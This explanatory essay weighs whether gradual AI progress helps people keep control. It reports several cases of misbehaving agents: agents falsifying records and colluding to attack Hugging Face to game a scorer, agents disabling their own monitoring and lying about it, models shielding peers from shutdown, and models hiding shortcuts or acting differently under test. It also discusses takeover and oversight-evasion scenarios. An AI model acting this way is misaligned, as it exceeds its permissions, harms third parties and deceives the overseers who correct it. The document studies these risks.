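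The effect depended on the instructions. When both players were told to maximize their own points, models that thought they were playing themselves contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more per round. When both were told to put the common good first, they contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less. Both effects mostly disappeared, with differences of less than 0.7 points, when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules. So these models did not reliably cooperate more with their own copies, although all four are now old.

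*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, examined something closer to loyalty between different models. The researchers gave eight leading models ordinary tasks and told them about past dealings with another AI. Without being told to, all eight sometimes misbehaved to protect the other AI from shutdown. They did so more often when it had been cooperative, in up to 99% of trials. This is evidence against the idea that rival AI systems would naturally check one another. But the researchers contrived the situations, and the models may have been imitating stories about loyal robots in their training data. Such models could still be dangerous, but their behaviour might not carry over to a long conflict with people.

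### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them completely isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used to install software.

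METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote in their reasoning.

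The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. Many recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected it to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers.

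The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. One gave out roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. They developed simple conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help everyone else. Recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose and pressed them to volunteer. Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find only a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the agents didn't free-ride and were often eager to help even when they had nothing to gain.

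This is strong evidence that copies can find one another without their developer's permission, divide up a large project and make sacrifices for it. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

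The incident is much weaker evidence about the agents' goals. They had similar problems and the same reason to fool the scorer, so helping the group often meant helping themselves. Nothing suggests that they aimed to harm people or stay in control of anything after the test. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least 7% of the records contained falsified entries, but these were small trials of a method for deceiving the scorer. One reader of Cotra's post suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were simply trying too hard to complete a task.

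The agents didn't always coordinate well. They duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict, and during the period METR studied they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol did about 5%, so the incident provides little evidence about cooperation between rival companies' systems. According to the version of the report posted on LessWrong, at least one agent concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. A single refusal made no difference because the attack by then didn't need every agent.

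Cotra is much more alarmed. Six months before the incident, researchers knew of cheating in which single agents tampered with their own tests. She says the incident feels more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. She thinks they could then recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company's work.

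Her forecast combines two trends, and one could continue without the other. The incident shows a large increase in scale and cooperation, but a hidden operation would need a goal that lasts beyond any one test. Agents that cooperate to pass a test have less reason to cooperate once it is over. Later agents could develop a more lasting shared goal, for instance if training rewarded them for getting good scores by any means, but the incident doesn't show how likely that is. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded some relevant events, including a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

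### Does coordination grow with numbers?

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) recreates the incident on a small scale, since researchers can't rerun it. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same four-question quiz. Each copy has notes with the answers to two of the questions, and the instructions forbid sharing. All the copies can write on a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so one copy can read another's note only by guessing the page's exact title. The answers are random numbers, so no copy can answer from prior knowledge.

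Averaged over five models, a copy that lacked an answer got it from another copy's page 17% of the time with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Copies in larger groups succeed more often partly because more copies post each answer, so it is more likely that one of them has picked the title another copy will try. For groups of up to 16, the researchers could predict the rate quite accurately from the behaviour of pairs. In the largest groups, most models broke the rule more than predicted, because copies also responded to what they saw others doing.

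The rate varied widely by model. With 128 copies, it was 93% for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 13% for Qwen3-32B. More capable models didn't cheat more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers when the rule forbade it, but did so 55% of the time when the researchers removed the rule, so they were able to coordinate but obeyed the rule. Two newer Claude models rarely shared answers even without the rule. A large population of copies therefore won't necessarily conspire, and how developers train a model seems to matter more than how many copies they run.

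Mixing two models in one group reduced cheating below the weighted average of their separate rates, because each model's copies tended to choose titles that the other's didn't. This is some evidence that rival owners' systems would find it harder to combine. However, the only obstacle was that the two models' copies had no agreed place to meet, and models that could search for one another's messages, as the agents in the real incident could, might overcome it easily. Tan and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which agents made about 17,000 edits to a German public wiki in May and June, mainly to help one another with their tasks. The people who reported that case think it was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

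### Could law and trade keep the peace?

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI systems will share our values. In *Prefer Law to Values* he compares the question to choosing a country to move to. Most people would ask whether they could earn a living there, buy what they wanted and be safe from robbery, rather than study a survey of the inhabitants' beliefs. While AI systems are roughly our equals, he argues, we should want them to be capable trading partners that obey the law. Once they are far more capable, we will be like someone choosing a country to retire in. We would have little to sell, but we could live well on our savings if the inhabitants respected our property.

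His later post *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with strangers. On this view, a large number of AI systems could be reassuring, because they would need law to settle disputes among themselves. *The case for AI property rights* argues that they would then have a selfish reason to respect human property, even after human labour became worthless, because seizing that property would weaken the rules that protect their own.

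That protection works only if AI systems can't easily make an exception for humans. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, raises a deeper doubt. Law is useful to people partly because we have limited memories, favour our friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so AI systems without those limitations have less reason to value it. If a million copies can already work together, as the July incident makes more plausible, they may not need courts to keep the peace among themselves.

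The basic problem in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* is that, at first glance, a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever the property was worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. The writer had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, but had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most detailed case for law. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If it shares 40% of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to attack before it can. Both sides may attack even though both would be better off at peace, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

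Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to switch AI systems off wouldn't solve the problem, because people couldn't credibly commit to keeping the promise. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a medical discovery. Each trade would leave both sides better off, and the prospect of further trades would make peace more valuable to them than war.

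They also give an example of why even enemies may prefer to bargain. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% on average from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than 40% is better for both. The table extends the example to cases in which AI systems are stronger.

| AI systems' chance of winning | What they can expect from war | What people can expect from war | Left to bargain over |
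|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 75% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 4% | 20% |

A bargain is possible in every row, so in this model greater numbers don't have to lead to war. But they make peace worse for people, who might have to settle for little more than 4% in the last row. If war destroyed only 1% of resources instead of 20%, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war would almost disappear. People who expect AI growth to put them in the last row in a few years also have a reason to fight while their chances are still even, unless AI systems can convincingly promise not to use their future strength.

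Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce because copies could soon outnumber people many times over, and if they coordinated, the other rights might no longer give them enough reason to keep the peace. They also oppose a right to self-improvement and broad rights to privacy. Their proposal depends on somebody limiting the number of copies, but the owners of AI systems have a commercial reason to make more, and denying the systems a right to reproduce does not stop their owners from copying them.

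It is also unclear whether people would have anything to trade. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 repairs, while a person can do one unit of research or one repair. For each repair, the AI gives up 10 units of research, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person does the repairs in exchange for between one and 10 units of research each.

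Cheap copies weaken this argument, because the principle guarantees a gain from trade but not a living wage. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, and that copy does 10 repairs an hour, nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents for a repair. Human wages would hold up better if chips were so scarce that every copy had more valuable work to do, which is roughly what Salib and Goldstein expect. Otherwise people would have to live on what they already owned, as in Hanson's retirement. In a forum discussion of the article, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would end up owning everything, and was told that this depends largely on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something.

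### Does AI need a civilization first?

Karnofsky and the supporters of law and trade both treat AI systems as a population comparable to a human society. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the comparison in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the book's online supplement. They argue that people need a civilization to conquer the world because each person can do so little alone. An AI could be much more capable than any person, so one running copy needn't correspond to one person.

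They also think that once AI had the necessary ability, large numbers of copies would soon follow. For example, only expensive computers could recognize speech at first, but within a few years ordinary ones could too. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025, soon after its release. The first AI that could take over with a million copies would therefore soon have a million copies. It could also use human factories and power stations until it had built its own.

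Most estimates of how many copies existing hardware could run support their point about numbers, though the first systems to match top human experts might be scarce for a while. Their point about ability depends on AI going well beyond human level, which Karnofsky deliberately left out of his argument. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail against such an AI. If it could do every kind of work without limit and win a war while losing almost nothing, it would have no reason to trade with people.

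## Does continuous progress make it easier for people to keep control?

Continuous progress probably makes it easier for people to keep control of AI, mainly because it gives them weaker systems to study before dangerous ones exist. How much it helps depends on how fast progress is and how people use the time. If progress is fast enough, one company can get far ahead of the others without any jump in ability. People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI system attacking them. The events of 2026 are a partial test, because AI companies had many small warnings to learn from.

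### The hopeful case

The case for optimism combines arguments from Grace, Christiano and Karnofsky:

1. No single company or AI system gets a decisive lead. AI Impacts says that such a lead arguably requires a large discontinuity, and Grace thinks a takeover without one is possible but less likely.
2. Weaker systems reveal problems first. Christiano expects merely powerful AI to come before overwhelmingly powerful AI, so its faults should appear while people can still correct them.
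3. Researchers can test fixes on the weaker systems. Christiano expects some time to experiment with different approaches to safety.
4. Institutions adapt. Christiano thinks it will be obvious that AI is transforming the world well before it could destroy us, which gives governments time to respond.
5. People use AI systems they trust to study and restrain dangerous ones. Karnofsky makes this argument in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023).

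Neither Christiano nor Karnofsky thinks continuous progress guarantees safety. Christiano warned in *Takeoff speeds* that the whole process might take only a few years, and that we could easily fail if we didn't prepare. Karnofsky says adapting to problems as they arise is usually the right approach, but he fears AI will move too fast for it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but a bad place to ski.

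Astral Codex Ten points out that a gradual takeoff also has a disadvantage, because it would leave the outcome to competition among many companies and governments, with nobody in overall control. In a sudden takeoff, a single careful developer could in principle do everything right, though it would have to prepare without being able to experiment.

### Could one company still pull far ahead?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a decisive lead is possible even if progress is gradual. He assumed, as Christiano predicted, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project or system would become able to take over the world.

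Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The same advantage should take a lead of only three years if progress becomes 10 times faster, or about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

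Even when progress is continuous, a lead of fixed length produces a larger gap in capability if progress is faster. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival. If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, the lead is three-quarters of a doubling, so the company's systems score 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as high as its rival's. If capability doubles every two weeks, three months contain about 6.5 doublings, so the company's systems score 2^6.5, or about 90, times as high.

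The company would have to stay three months ahead while everything sped up. Kokotajlo thought this was plausible because a company could keep its discoveries secret and live on investors' money. Spies might not help its rivals enough to catch up. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to stop its early industrial techniques from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought an AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

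In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he later explained that he had mistakenly confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A company's lead in time would stay constant in the same way if each company relied entirely on its own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only slightly, and at higher speed the second car covers it in much less time.

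The table shows both extremes for a company that starts three months ahead.

| Capability doubles every | Value of the lead if it stays three months long | Length of the lead if it stays 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 3 months |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 23 days |
| 2 weeks | 90-fold | 10 or 11 days |

The outcome depends on how much of a company's progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo accepts that his original argument failed, but he thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably have enough of an advantage. If AI is now speeding up research inside Anthropic, as METR concluded, and other companies can't use the same systems, the leader's own work will matter more.

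Secrecy would have the same effect. Kokotajlo predicted that the leading companies would "go quiet" as progress accelerated. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding its best model for safety or to build up a lead.

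Christiano accepts that a major nation could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he doesn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and trickery. He usually imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken it over. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky (2023) also worries about an authoritarian government that builds or steals a leading system. He thinks a lead of a few months could give that government technology effectively hundreds of years ahead.

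### Would small problems give enough warning?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has described how continuous progress could help in practice. Developers train a large model and regularly test it on tasks designed to reveal deception. If its ability to deceive grows smoothly, it should at some stage try to deceive people and do it badly. Developers can then test remedies, and slow or stop training if the ability starts to rise steeply.

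Smooth growth in capability doesn't guarantee that safety methods will keep working. Kulveit himself says that continuity doesn't solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Suppose an overseer's chance of catching a deceptive model depends on the difference in their abilities, following the curve Epoch AI uses to relate a model's ability to its test scores. An overseer three units ahead would catch the model about 95% of the time, and one three units behind would catch it about 5% of the time. The model's ability could rise at a constant rate while oversight went from reliable to nearly useless.

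An AI's behaviour can change more abruptly than its abilities. Yudkowsky argues (in Yudkowsky and Christiano) that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because people would notice the other 5%, but that an AI certain it can hide everything has no such reason. A small increase in ability could therefore remove the AI's reason to hold back, and people would see no takeover attempt until the AI expected to succeed.

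Yudkowsky also says that after any sudden change, someone will be able to find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Once researchers find the right measure, they see that the growth rate was constant. So a smooth trend is a useful warning only if people know beforehand which measure to watch and what level is dangerous.

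Christiano is more hopeful about learning from experiments. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure used to score it, before it becomes dangerous. If AI systems turn out to deceive their developers deliberately, he thinks there is a better than even chance that researchers can study that before it becomes dangerous too.

Karnofsky worries most that fixes may only appear to work. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while officials caught many of his rivals using drugs, but had hidden his own drug use better. Suppose 5% of a company's AI systems misbehave openly and another 1% misbehave only when they can get away with it. If the company trains away all the misbehaviour it can see, its recorded incidents fall to zero, and it could conclude that it has completely fixed the problem even though 1%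 of its systems are still dangerous.

There is some evidence that training can make a model's shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Tests are also becoming harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

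Successfully fixing small failures can leave people less prepared for larger ones. Christiano (2019) points out in *What failure looks like* that if developers are good at correcting small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one alarming enough to make people commit to a deeper solution.

Karnofsky doubts that even dramatic warnings would be enough. In his story, AI systems at a bank disable its security so that another AI can steal a huge sum, and a new party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country after AI systems manipulate or bribe its members. Many people call for a halt, but others dismiss the incidents as anomalies or say that a rival country will catch up. By the time anyone diagnoses an incident, developers have replaced the AI responsible with a much better one. Karnofsky says the details are very unlikely to match what happens. Still, the story illustrates that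 a warning is useful only if people agree on what it means and have time to act on it.

Yudkowsky thinks governments would react to AI as they did to Covid, when regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries that had enough vaccine didn't rush to build more factories. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* adds that gradual danger may get less scrutiny than sudden danger. When a project has an obvious threshold, such as switching on a particle collider or setting off the first nuclear bomb, people know when to stop and check the risks. If capabilities grow slowly, researchers may not check each small step carefully. This is a guess from a few examples, but it suggests that developers should set thresholds in advance rather than wait for something to look alarming.

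### Using AI to make AI safe

Karnofsky says there is a lot to hate about leaving safety research to AI systems that people don't yet trust. But he thinks it could work, because large numbers of roughly human-level systems might do the equivalent of thousands of years of research in a few months. If that means years of one person's work, the 20,000 expert-level workers in Greenblatt's low estimate would be enough, since they would do 5,000 years of work in three months.

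This plan needs a period in which AI systems are good enough to do the research but either can't sabotage it or don't try to. Continuous progress makes such a period more likely, though not necessarily long. Kulveit suggests that people might first align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to help keep its successors aligned. The risk of failure would build up with each generation. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of success, the chance of ten succeeding in a row would be about 60%.

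Current models aren't yet reliable enough to do safety research alone, because they judge safety proposals poorly and sometimes overstate their results. An AI that checks another AI's research may also share its blind spots. Developers also have to be willing to devote computing power to safety research. In Karnofsky's story, AI systems do useful safety research, but it gets far less attention and money than making AI more powerful.

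Good research wouldn't be enough if someone else could still run a dangerous system. Karnofsky hopes that safe AI systems would outnumber dangerous ones and help people measure the danger and stop any developer that refused to be tested, much as law-abiding people keep the many bad people in society in check. The greater number of safe systems would then help people keep control. But a gradual takeoff could also mean that many companies have powerful systems by then, so the safe ones would have to withstand dangerous ones already in use.

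### Losing influence without an attack

Christiano describes two ways people could lose control even with several years of gradual change. One comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning is very good at pursuing measurable goals because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whatever works.

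In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would at first notice when a measure went wrong and correct it. As society became more complicated, correcting measures would itself need AI, which would again pursue something measurable. Police forces might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. Many people would be getting richer, so experts could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

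His other route ends more abruptly. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain it. They would make themselves useful until people depended on them so heavily that society couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. A war or serious cyberattack might then set off a series of failures. Or there might be no visible catastrophe, and military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

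*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the problem of measurable goals is likely enough to worry about. The scenario requires machine learning to widen the gap between what people want and what they can measure much more than human institutions already do. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, raised a different objection: readers might wrongly imagine a loss of control without any force behind it. He thinks AI systems in these scenarios would end up controlling or building the robot armies that matter. If so, a gradual loss of influence could be an early stage of a takeover instead of an alternative to one.

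*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI system sought power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces them, institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

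Wages make up about 60% of American national income. In the table, human and AI labor combined still earn 60%, divided in proportion to how much work each does. The output figures are invented.

| Share of work done by AI | Total output | Wages as a share of output | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 50% | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 0.6% | 18 |

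When AI does half the work, workers earn 50% more in total than they did at the start, but their share of the economy has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People may feel prosperous while what they want matters less and less to businesses. By the last row, a strike by every human worker would hardly affect output. People with no income besides wages could struggle to afford land, energy or food if AI-run businesses could outbid them. The researchers call this absolute disempowerment.

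People could still receive money from investments or the government, but the government would also depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-funded states, which are often less accountable to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Automated police and armies would remove another check, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers.

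Kulveit and colleagues say competition would make this hard to resist, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. They also say that making each AI system do what its designers want isn't enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the scenario in which people lose influence to AI for treating people as onlookers. He says it includes feedback that worsens the loss but none that slows it. Past technological change repeatedly provoked organized resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI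 at different speeds, so people might not lose influence everywhere at once.

Jedlička's criticism gives reason to think a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but resistance doesn't always succeed. He says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests aren't large enough to stop AI from spreading. He also thinks resistance could grow into serious social conflict, which is one of the conditions in which Christiano fears a sudden collapse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-powered surveillance and security forces to make revolt much harder.

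The argument that people could gradually lose control to AI is weakest in its claim that the loss would be irreversible. While people still do much of the work and control the government, they can tax AI profits, spread ownership more widely or reserve some decisions for humans. Those measures would be far easier to pass when AI does half the work than when it does 99%. Gradual change gives people time to pass them, but also makes it easy to delay.

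### Did people learn from the warnings of 2026?

Weaker systems revealed problems in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. By mid-October, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

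Companies often took months to detect or report these problems. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). With time horizons doubling about every three months, the best models could have been able to do tasks twice as long by then. This resembles Karnofsky's worry that developers will have moved on to a better AI by the time people understand what the last one did.

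Companies changed some of their practices. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). In October it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

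Embedded evaluators can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to publish. But Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed was heavily redacted. Evaluators also can't stop a company from training or using a model.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, so the delay isn't clear evidence that the company was learning from its warnings.

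The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Kokotajlo, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about a twentieth of the six weeks. The effect is small because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the next model safer, but it gives everyone else almost no extra time.

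Governments have started to respond too. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six large companies voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Most measures in one of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to start. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

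Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only one company waited while capability doubled every four months, its rivals would gain on it by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, which would erase most or all of a three-month lead. A company therefore has little reason to wait alone, even if it takes the warnings seriously.

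*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that today's leading companies may find it easier to coordinate than the companies or governments that might replace them. A rule that applied only to American companies could still let Chinese developers catch up. Kokotajlo and his co-authors address that problem in *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap. According to Lawfare, they propose that the United States and China delay superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.
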